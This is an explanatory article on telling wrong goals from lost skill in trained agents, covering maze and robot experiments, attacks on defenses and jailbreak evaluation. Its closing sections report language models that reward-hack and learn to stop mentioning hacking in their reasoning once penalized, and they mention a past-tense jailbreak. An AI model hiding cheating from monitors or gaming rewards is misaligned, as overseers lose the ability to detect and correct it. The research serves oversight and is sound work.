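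If an agent follows instructions, the experimenter can also test it by telling it the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. The Thinking model scored 48 without instructions. They conclude that missing instructions don't explain most of the gap, although by these figures the instruction closed 54% of it. The rest is probably a difference in skill.

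### Lost skill or wrong goal?

Moving the cheese can also make the maze harder. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes to a goal. It chose the best move less often as the mazes grew and the walls became denser, so a lower score after such a change may reflect only a longer or more complicated route.

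To control for difficulty, they reflected, rotated or transposed each maze, or swapped the start with the goal. All of these changes preserve the length of the shortest route, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance.

In the next test, the mazes contained a key but no door to open. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so its success rate alone would not have revealed its attraction to the key. It picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key.

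It also helps to count the runs in which the agent reaches no object. Brown and Young recorded which of two objects their agents reached first, and how often an agent reached neither within 200 steps. An agent that reaches the wrong object has shown that it can navigate, while one that reaches neither may be unable to.

Langosco and colleagues likewise counted CoinRun agents that died or got stuck separately from those that ran past the coin. But they counted deaths in levels where the coin was mostly in its usual place, so that figure doesn't directly show whether the agents kept their skills when the coin was moved. They probably did, since moving the coin doesn't move the obstacles.

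### Agents and devices

A more formal test compares two explanations of the path an agent took, one based on goals and the other on mechanics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some systems the first way and others the second. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help predict its curved path, but saying that a Go program wants to win is a far shorter explanation of its moves than a list of its weights.

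In the test, an *agent* mostly takes the best available move toward some goal, and a *device* follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does. Let p_agent(τ) be the probability of the path τ, averaged over all the goals on a list, and p_device(τ) its probability averaged over all the rules on another list. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)).

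Langosco and colleagues applied this formula to four kinds of path in a 20×20 grid, where every open square was a possible goal. The devices could react only to their last move and the type of square in front of them, such as a wall or an empty square. In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means the explanation fits better.

| Case | Path | −ln p_agent | −ln p_device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
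| As in training | Shortest route to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest route to the usual place, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves, unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest route to the moved goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For goal misgeneralization, the two figures differ by 15.9, so the path is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. For the capability failure, the path is about 20 times as probable under the device explanation. The test gives the misgeneralizing and robust cases the same probability because both head efficiently for a goal. The return distinguishes them, since only the robust one reaches the right place.

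The probabilities make the results look more impressive than they are, because the researchers scripted all four paths. The random walk, for example, imitates a policy that has memorized one route. The experiment shows that the formula works on clear-cut cases, but trained networks may behave in less clear-cut ways. Langosco and colleagues also left out a feature of the original test that allows an agent to switch goals during a run. They acknowledge that a useful list of goals is hard to write and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

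The answer also depends on what is on the two lists, so Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability. If the list of devices included the rule "from any square, take the shortest route to the corner", the corner-seeking mouse would look much more like a device.

### Can behavior settle the question?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises a deeper objection. It divides behavior into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. It proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

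Suppose a mouse runs to the corner and ignores the cheese. It could be a skilled planner with a reward for reaching the corner. It could also be a planner that always picks the worst action, with a penalty for reaching the corner. Or it could have a reward for reaching the cheese and a planner that ignores rewards and always runs to the corner. The mouse would make the same moves in every maze under all three explanations, so watching it in more mazes won't show which one is correct.

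Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Any explanation that fits the policy can be used to compute it, and a few more lines of code can then define a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This trivial explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest one. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

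Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring what people want, but the proof also applies to a trained network. In response to the proof, they argue that since people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation, called *normative assumptions*. The agent-and-device test relies on the normative assumption that agents mostly choose good moves, which rules out the planner that always picks the worst.

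An experimenter can also intervene by designing the environments in which the agent acts. According to Arghal and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that this can in principle identify the agent's goal. The result requires that the agent observes everything, acts optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments, but an experimenter who suspects a capability failure can't assume the last two.

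Retraining provides evidence that passive observation can't. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a mouse that ignored the moved cheese was capable of fetching it if it learns to do so much faster than an untrained network does. This also assumes that brief training brings out a skill the mouse already had. Giving an untrained network the same brief training shows how much skill that training can create from scratch.

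An experiment can score the same behavior under two reward functions chosen beforehand, without having to identify the mouse's goal uniquely. It can separately measure how efficiently the mouse moves. The theorem doesn't affect these measurements, but it limits what they imply about mazes the experimenter hasn't tried.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can examine the inside of a trained network for evidence that its behavior alone doesn't provide. Mini and colleagues, who had found channels that track the cheese in a network that moves a mouse through mazes, also used the network's internal activity to steer it. They recorded the activity in the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

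A similar vector for the top right corner showed the reverse pattern. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. So adding or subtracting these vectors doesn't simply raise or lower how much the mouse values each place. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the subtraction may affect perception more than preference.

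The researchers also measured how well edits to the cheese-tracking channels steered the mouse. The mouse's average chance per step of walking straight to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

After these edits, the mouse often walked competently to the new target, so its ability to navigate wasn't tied to the corner. When it ignores distant cheese, the reason is probably not a general inability to navigate. However, the method requires an internal representation of the target to edit, and Trinh and colleagues suspect that a CoinRun agent may not represent the coin at all.

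Arghal and colleagues later applied a similar method to another agent, GPT-OSS-20B. They trained small networks, called probes, to read the positions of the agent and the goal from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. When the model takes a wrong turn, such a map could show whether it encoded the wrong position for the goal or encoded the right one and went elsewhere.

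A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) checks for this by reading a network's plans from its activity, then altering that activity to test whether the network's behavior changes.

Some policies are simple enough to read directly. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained a decision tree, a chain of if-then rules, as the policy for an agent in a world with lava. Reading the rules exposed the policy's weakness before any test, and the agent did get stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Marton presents this as a way to detect goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck could also be a capability failure. Separately scoring whether the agent reaches the goal's old position would help distinguish the two.

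### A crossed design for the maze

A better experiment gives every trained agent the same four tests. For the mouse, the true reward is for reaching the cheese, which is nearly always in the top right corner during training. The four tests are as follows:

| | Clean picture | Attacked picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheese in the top right corner** | Unchanged | Perturbed |
| **Mirror image of the same maze, with the cheese at top left** | Proxy separated from true reward | Both changes |

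Mirroring moves the cheese without changing the length of any route. It also makes a mouse heading for the top right unlikely to reach the cheese by accident.

In each test, the experimenter records three percentages. The true return is the share of runs that reach the cheese, and the proxy return is the share that reach the top right corner. The skill check is the share of moves that are "clean", meaning they neither hit a wall nor undo the previous move. It excludes moves made at dead ends and any made after the mouse first reaches the cheese or the corner. In a corridor, a mouse moving at random makes a clean move a quarter of the time. The check doesn't depend on where the mouse is going, so it also works for a mouse with a third goal that nobody thought of.

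Four training methods cover the main possibilities: ordinary training, Zhang and colleagues' penalty against false observations, regret-based selection of levels, and the last two combined. The experiment also needs several controls.

In a **goal-blind baseline**, each trained mouse repeats the tests with the cheese erased from the image it sees but still counted in the score. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test with an invisible coin. If erasing the cheese barely changes the true return, the mouse was reaching the cheese by accident.

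The attacker has full access to each finished network and searches for new perturbations against it, within limits that leave the cheese and walls visible to a person. Reusing perturbations computed for the ordinary mouse would make the defended mice look safer than they are. The retrained Go programs likewise looked safe until researchers trained new adversaries against them.

The experiment should use several random seeds, because a wrong goal may appear in only some training runs. If one run in ten produces a wrong goal, five runs have a 41% chance of including at least one such failure, and 30 runs have a 96% chance. The experimenter should report every run. Leike and colleagues trained 20 copies of each agent and dropped the worst quarter to reduce noise, but doing that here could remove the failures the experiment is meant to find.

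The experiment varies the share of distinguishing levels in training, using 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If it tested only one share, two methods might look equally good because both had plenty of distinguishing levels, or equally bad because neither had any.

Testing four methods at five shares, with 30 seeds for each combination, requires training 600 mice. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours of processor time for 200 million training steps, so training 600 mice for that many steps each would take about 18,000 hours. Brown and Young needed far less training in smaller mazes, so a version that uses less processor time is feasible.

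### Reading the results

All the numbers in this table are invented. They show possible averages over 30 seeds when 0.1% of the training levels are distinguishing. Each cell gives the true return, the proxy return and the skill check, in percent. In the first two tests, the cheese is in the corner, so the true and proxy returns are the same.

| Mouse and training | Unchanged | Perturbed | Separated | Both |
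|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary | 96 / 96 / 95 | 10 / 10 / 35 | 5 / 94 / 95 | 1 / 93 / 95 |
| B: penalty | 94 / 94 / 95 | 88 / 88 / 93 | 5 / 92 / 95 | 2 / 91 / 93 |
| C: regret-based | 95 / 95 / 95 | 11 / 11 / 36 | 90 / 6 / 94 | 9 / 10 / 35 |
| D: both methods | 93 / 93 / 94 | 87 / 87 / 92 | 88 / 6 / 93 | 55 / 34 / 91 |
| E: penalty, smaller network | 95 / 95 / 95 | 85 / 85 / 91 | 17 / 15 / 33 | 8 / 9 / 30 |

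Mouse A has both weaknesses. Under attack it bumps into walls, and in mirrored mazes it moves efficiently to the empty corner. If it also reaches the cheese in 4% of mirrored mazes when the cheese is invisible, then its 5% success rate when the cheese is visible is mostly luck. When the mazes are mirrored and the mouse is attacked, its skill check stays at 95. This doesn't show that the mouse is robust to the attack, because the attacker is trying to keep it away from the cheese and has little need to interfere when it is already running to the wrong corner.

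Mouse B withstands the attack and still goes to the wrong place, so it is adversarially robust but has a proxy goal. Mouse C follows the cheese to its new position but loses its way when the picture is changed slightly, so it has the intended goal but is not adversarially robust.

Mouse D passes both single tests, and only the combined test reveals its failure. The attack alone lowers its rate of reaching the cheese by 6 points, and mirroring alone lowers it by 5. If these losses added up, it would reach the cheese in 82% of runs with both changes, but it does so in only 55%. Its moves remain clean, and it goes to the corner in 34% of runs, up from 6%. Most likely, the attack disrupts its perception of the cheese and it falls back on the corner. The average could also come from a split among the 30 mice, with some doing well and others nearly always going to the corner, so the experimenter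 should look at each seed before settling on an explanation.

Mouse E has a capability failure. In mirrored mazes, it reaches the cheese and the corner about equally often, and its score on the skill check falls close to that of random movement. It still has a higher true return than mouse A because wandering sometimes leads to the cheese. Someone who compared only true returns might conclude that E had learned a better goal.

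### The same design for a robot

The maze tests a goal that an agent learned under a correct reward, whereas a control task can test a wrong reward that the designer supplied. Suppose a four-legged robot must walk down a 10-meter corridor to a marker and stay there. The true reward is 1 for each time step spent within half a meter of the marker, and the proxy reward is the distance moved forward. In ordinary levels, the marker is at the far wall, so a robot that runs to the wall scores high on both rewards. In distinguishing levels, the marker is halfway down the corridor, and a robot trained on the proxy runs past it.

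The same four tests apply here. The marker is either at the wall or halfway along, and an adversary either leaves the robot alone or pushes its body with limited force. For the goal-blind baseline, the experimenter removes the marker's position from the robot's observations.

The adversary has to minimize the true return. Pinto and colleagues' adversary minimized the robot's training reward, which here would mean holding the robot back. In a distinguishing level, this might keep the robot near the marker and raise its true return, so the attack would seem to help.

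Staying upright passes the skill check for walking, but a robot that has been rewarded only for moving forward may not know how to stop. To test this, the experimenter can train a copy of the robot's network and an untrained network on the true reward for the same small number of steps. If only the copy learns to stop at the marker, the robot needed little extra training to do so, and the wrong reward explains why it hadn't stopped there before.

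Training a second group of robots on the true reward makes the sweep over rarity more informative. As distinguishing levels become more common, these robots should learn to stop at the marker, while the robots trained on distance should keep running past it. If adding distinguishing levels fixes a robot's behavior, the robot had learned a wrong goal, but if the added levels make no difference, the designer should check the reward.

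### What current test suites supply

Existing robustness suites contain many of the parts needed for these tests, and *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has enough to build all four. It provides over 60 tasks, including mazes for a rolling ball and a four-legged robot, and experimenters can change the layout and goal of these mazes. Separate modules disturb the agent's observations, its actions, the reward it receives, or the environment. Users can combine these disturbances and can restrict them to testing.

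The suite also has tasks with misleading correlations. In one, a robot arm lifts an object whose position and color change together in a fixed pattern. This task is a good starting point for a test that separates a proxy from the true reward, but the experimenter would still have to choose the proxy and score it. The reward module can add random noise, but this tends to average out, unlike the error in a proxy reward.

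The adversarial mode accepts any algorithm as the attacker, so a user can train one against each defended agent. Gu and colleagues feature a language model that receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and outputs a false state. This attacker did more damage to a simulated robot than random noise did, but it is weaker in that it doesn't train against the particular policy it attacks.

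Gu and colleagues report returns in their main experiments, plus safety costs for tasks with safety limits, and usually measure robustness by performance in the original environment. For the mouse, a researcher would add the proxy return, the skill check and the run with invisible cheese. The Gridworlds already have separate proxy and true scores for their specification problems, but adversaries and changed environments appear in different worlds, so the results don't show how one agent responds to both.

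## How are the results misread?

Most robustness experiments measure only one or two of the quantities in the crossed design, so readers can easily mistake a score for evidence about something the experiment didn't measure.

### Does withstanding attacks show that the goal is right?

An agent that behaves the same way under attack looks dependable, and a reader may conclude that it pursues what its designer wanted. But researchers often measure only how far an attack changes a model's output. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define the worst case for an input x as

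δ*(x) = max_{x̃ ∈ C(x)} d(f(x), f(x̃)),

where f is the model, C(x) is the set of permitted alterations of x, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. The formula compares the model's output under attack with the same model's output without one, and the true reward doesn't appear in it. Like Zhang and colleagues' penalty, δ* is 0 for a mouse that runs to the corner whatever it sees.

Benchmarks for language models can mix the two questions together. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models may copy text even when nobody attacks them. Suppose half of a benchmark's requests ask for copyrighted text and half ask for help with a weapon. One model always copies the text and always refuses to help with the weapon, whether or not it is attacked.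 Another refuses every request until it is attacked, and then complies half the time. Both score 50% under attack, but the attacks changed only the second model's behavior.

Reporting the behavior with and without an attack would separate these cases. Assessing goals separately also helps. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers one of the company's language models, discusses jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) under protection against misuse, and discusses specification gaming and cheating in an alignment assessment. A good result on jailbreaks shows that the safeguards hold up against the attacks tried, but it doesn't show whether the model cheats on ordinary tasks.

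### How low is a low return?

A fall in return doesn't show that an agent learned the wrong goal, because a mouse that gets lost in a maze also misses the cheese. It can also be unclear whether a return is low. Langosco and colleagues set no threshold, but for CoinRun they used as a baseline the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline implied, so although they did badly, they weren't ignoring the coin completely.

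The November 2026 paper *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* examines the reference points that researchers commonly use and finds problems with each.

| Reference point | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Best possible return, as in regret | An agent can fall well short of it and still do good |
| Worst possible return | It represents an agent that sets out to do harm, whereas the usual worry is harm as a side effect |
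| Return from random actions | Random actions barely affect some environments and could wreck others |
| Return of a chosen reference policy | The policy may be very good, so falling below it need not mean harm, and a single threshold gives no scale |

The paper proposes two other reference points. The *baseline value*, V₀, is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. An agent whose return is lower than this has made things worse, but the damage may be as minor as a broken vase, so the definition needs a second point to measure how bad it is. This is the *orthogonal value*, V⊥, the expected true return of a course of events unrelated to what people want.

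The paper explains orthogonal value with the building game Minecraft. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city, and then every block in the world is replaced with a random one. The city is gone, and the random blocks almost certainly don't form another building the player would want. They are also very unlikely to form anything the player would detest, such as a city of giant spiders. Orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above the worst case.

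Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

In the paper's numerical example, the state of the world is a position on a 48×48 grid. Reward is high near one randomly placed square and low near another. People have already brought the world fairly close to the good square and keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favorable starting point and 3.7 from the improvement people are expected to make. The orthogonal value is 0, because the good and bad squares cancel out on average. An agent that earns 7 does harm, but undoes only about a tenth of the benefit. An agent that earns 3.9 undoes half, and one that earns more than 7.8 helps, even if a better agent would have earned more.

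If the only reward in the maze is 1 for reaching the cheese, the scale doesn't apply, because a maze with no mouse earns 0 and a mouse can't earn less. The corner-seeking mouse and the CoinRun agent missed a reward but did no damage. The agent that followed a bad partner through the colored spheres, however, accumulated negative reward and did worse than no agent at all.

Both values are hard to calculate outside small examples. The paper computes them exactly only for the grid, and its argument about Minecraft is informal. An experimenter can still report the return obtained without any agent, which is often easy to measure and is not included in a regret score.

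### What does a failed attack prove?

An attack that changes a model's output by some amount proves that δ* is at least that large, while a certificate gives an upper bound on δ*. A failed attack shows only that δ* is at least zero, which was already known.

According to Schwinn and colleagues, later attacks got past more than 50 image-classifier defenses published at leading machine-learning venues. Many of these attacks used standard methods that already existed when the defense came out.

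Many of these defenses had only made the attacker's calculations harder. Suppose a designer protects the mouse by rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the picture reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. The attack fails, but slightly different pictures may still fool the mouse. An attacker can find them by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defense alters the picture at random instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations. These two techniques and a few similar principles broke most of the defenses.

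Simple checks can reveal a weak attack. An attack with more computing time should do at least as well as one with less. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed against a classifier, since it can replace the whole picture with another. If the defense appears to survive, the attack isn't working properly.

In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues warned that research on language models risked repeating this history. Text consists of separate words and symbols, so an attacker can't adjust it by small amounts, and automated attacks often failed even against models with no special defense. Human attackers did better, and combining human-designed prompts with automated search brought success rates close to 100%. The check with an unlimited attacker also stopped being useful, because attackers of language models could already write anything and still often failed.

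Mistakes may also go uncorrected for longer than they did with image classifiers. Testing someone else's defense on a large language model is expensive, so Schwinn and colleagues expected fewer researchers to try. Companies also change their models without explaining how. After a 2023 study found prompts that worked against several commercial models, some of the models became resistant to them. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the models themselves had improved or the companies had added a filter.

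The paper suggests testing attacks on a problem with a known solution. A researcher trains a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden phrase, then gives the model to an attacker. A successful input certainly exists, so if the attacker fails to find one, the attack has a weakness. The paper acknowledges that such exercises can miss important weaknesses. For example, people discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense got past the safeguards of most leading models at the time, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed.

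A failed attack is still useful evidence if researchers report how much computation the attacker used, what it knew about the defense and whether the attack passed these checks. The result shows that an attacker of that strength failed, but a new attacker might still succeed, as happened with the defended Go programs.

### Does a remedy carry over to another environment?

Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels did a lot to correct the CoinRun agent, but a change that small isn't always enough. The maze agent needed the cheese to vary over a fairly large region around the corner.

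The coin and cheese experiments differ in how strongly the altered levels penalize the proxy, as well as in the game. A randomly placed coin can be far from the wall, so running to the end is strongly penalized. Cheese a couple of squares from the corner penalizes the proxy much less, because a mouse heading for the corner will probably pass close to it. The share of altered levels and the size of each alteration both matter, and neither experiment varied the two together. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, the share of altered levels needed under random sampling differed tenfold from one proxy goal to another.

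The games themselves show the limits of varying the training levels. Langosco and colleagues adapted them from Procgen, a benchmark whose designers wanted agents to learn skills that carry over to new levels. The varied layouts helped the CoinRun agent learn such skills but did not correct its goal, because the coin's position never varied.

Defenses against attacks have the same limitation. Schwinn and colleagues note that an image classifier may withstand small changes to each pixel but still fail when the colors shift, the weather changes or someone adds a conspicuous patch to the scene. Korkmaz's results with brightness in Atari games fit this pattern.

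A successful remedy shows that one kind of variation corrected one proxy in one type of network. Repeating the experiment with more seeds makes that finding more certain but not broader. Trying a different kind of task is more informative. For regret-based training, the keys-and-chests task exposed a problem with estimated regret that the two cheese mazes had not.

### What does a demonstration of a wrong goal prove?

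A mouse running past the cheese to an empty corner is easily misread as proof that its network is a mesa-optimizer, which represents the corner as a goal and searches for a way to get there. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. An agent with a simple habit of moving right would behave much like one that plans a route to the right-hand wall. The experiments needed only to show that some plausible proxy explained the behavior.

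Their demonstrations also shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often agents learn wrong goals, because the researchers deliberately removed every level that could have corrected the agent. The demonstrations only show what happens when an agent does learn a wrong goal.

Hadshar (2023) raised both objections in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. The review found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified objectives, including cases of harm outside the laboratory. One such system, used in healthcare, predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Unequal access to care meant lower spending on Black patients, so the system rated them as less sick than they were.

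Hadshar's review found only demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, some with very crude differences between training and testing, and no evidence of real-world harm. Its main example confuses CoinRun with the cheese maze, but the criticism applies to both. Hadshar also argued that researchers could observe only behavior, so they couldn't establish what goal a system had learned, if any.

The review adds that a wrong goal is often hard to tell from a lack of skill. Suppose a system learns from its training pictures that tumors photographed next to a ruler are malignant. It could be described as pursuing the wrong goal, finding rulers, or as being bad at diagnosing cancer. Hadshar points out that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose wrong goal makes it fail so visibly.

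Later evidence answers some of these objections. Mini and colleagues edited the internals of a maze-solving network and changed where the mouse went, so researchers can now do more than watch behavior. Brown and Young predicted which objects hundreds of agents would choose, which suggests that learned preferences are stable enough to study systematically. But both results come from small mazes that researchers built for the purpose.

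Language models provide evidence from more realistic training, but that evidence is harder to interpret. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that increasingly wrote about whether someone was testing its alignment. The initial interpretation was that the model wanted to find out whether it was being tested or whether the scenario was real. On closer inspection, neither question seemed especially important to it. In the paper's toy environment, further training made the model favor hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions.

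OpenAI warns that it may be hard to tell whether reasoning about oversight or feedback reflects a final aim or a means to another aim. The reward in this kind of training may also be flawed. If it is, a model that pursues reward against its instructions has not necessarily misgeneralized from a correct reward.

The evidence that agents can learn wrong goals is stronger than it was in 2023, but these studies don't show how often this happens. Estimating the frequency would require a sample of training tasks chosen without regard to whether they produce failures. The small number of reported cases doesn't show that wrong goals are rare either, because an agent with a proxy goal behaves well until it reaches a level where the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions.

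### Has a model that mentions cheating less stopped cheating?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search this text for signs of reward hacking. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a second model that reads the reasoning can be far better at catching reward hacking than one that has access only to actions and outputs. But if developers also penalize the model being monitored for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to conceal its cheating, as the paper's title suggests.

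Google has described a case where this seems to have happened by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts had been reaching a model's written reasoning during training. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the accompanying safety report. The data came from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

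| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who searched only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, but the solutions suggest that it had increased. The 36.4% in the last row is the share of hacks that the model didn't mention, though it is easily misread as the share of tasks on which the model cheated.

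Suppose the model made 100 hacks in some period early in training, and that the number rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did. It would then make 126 hacks in a similar period at the end. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged hacks would fall from about 89 to 80. By this rough calculation, acknowledged hacks fell by only 10%, so the 61% drop in vocabulary overstates even their decline. The model may have started to discuss each hack more briefly or in different words.

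In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, because a model that keeps training on an exploitable reward may hack more anyway.

A drop in mentions of cheating can mean that the model is cheating less or that it is hiding its cheating better. To tell which, a developer needs a measure that the penalty doesn't affect. The features of the finished solutions were that measure here, but they are also only a proxy for cheating. If developers started penalizing those features, the model could learn to avoid them and cheat in some other way.

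Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. The post warns that developers may miss cheating, or may notice bad behavior and wrongly conclude from innocent-looking reasoning that it was unintentional. If developers then use such a model's reasoning to start training the next one, the habit of concealment could partly carry over. The post adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on reading the model's reasoning, which limits how much these accidents undermine the report's conclusions.
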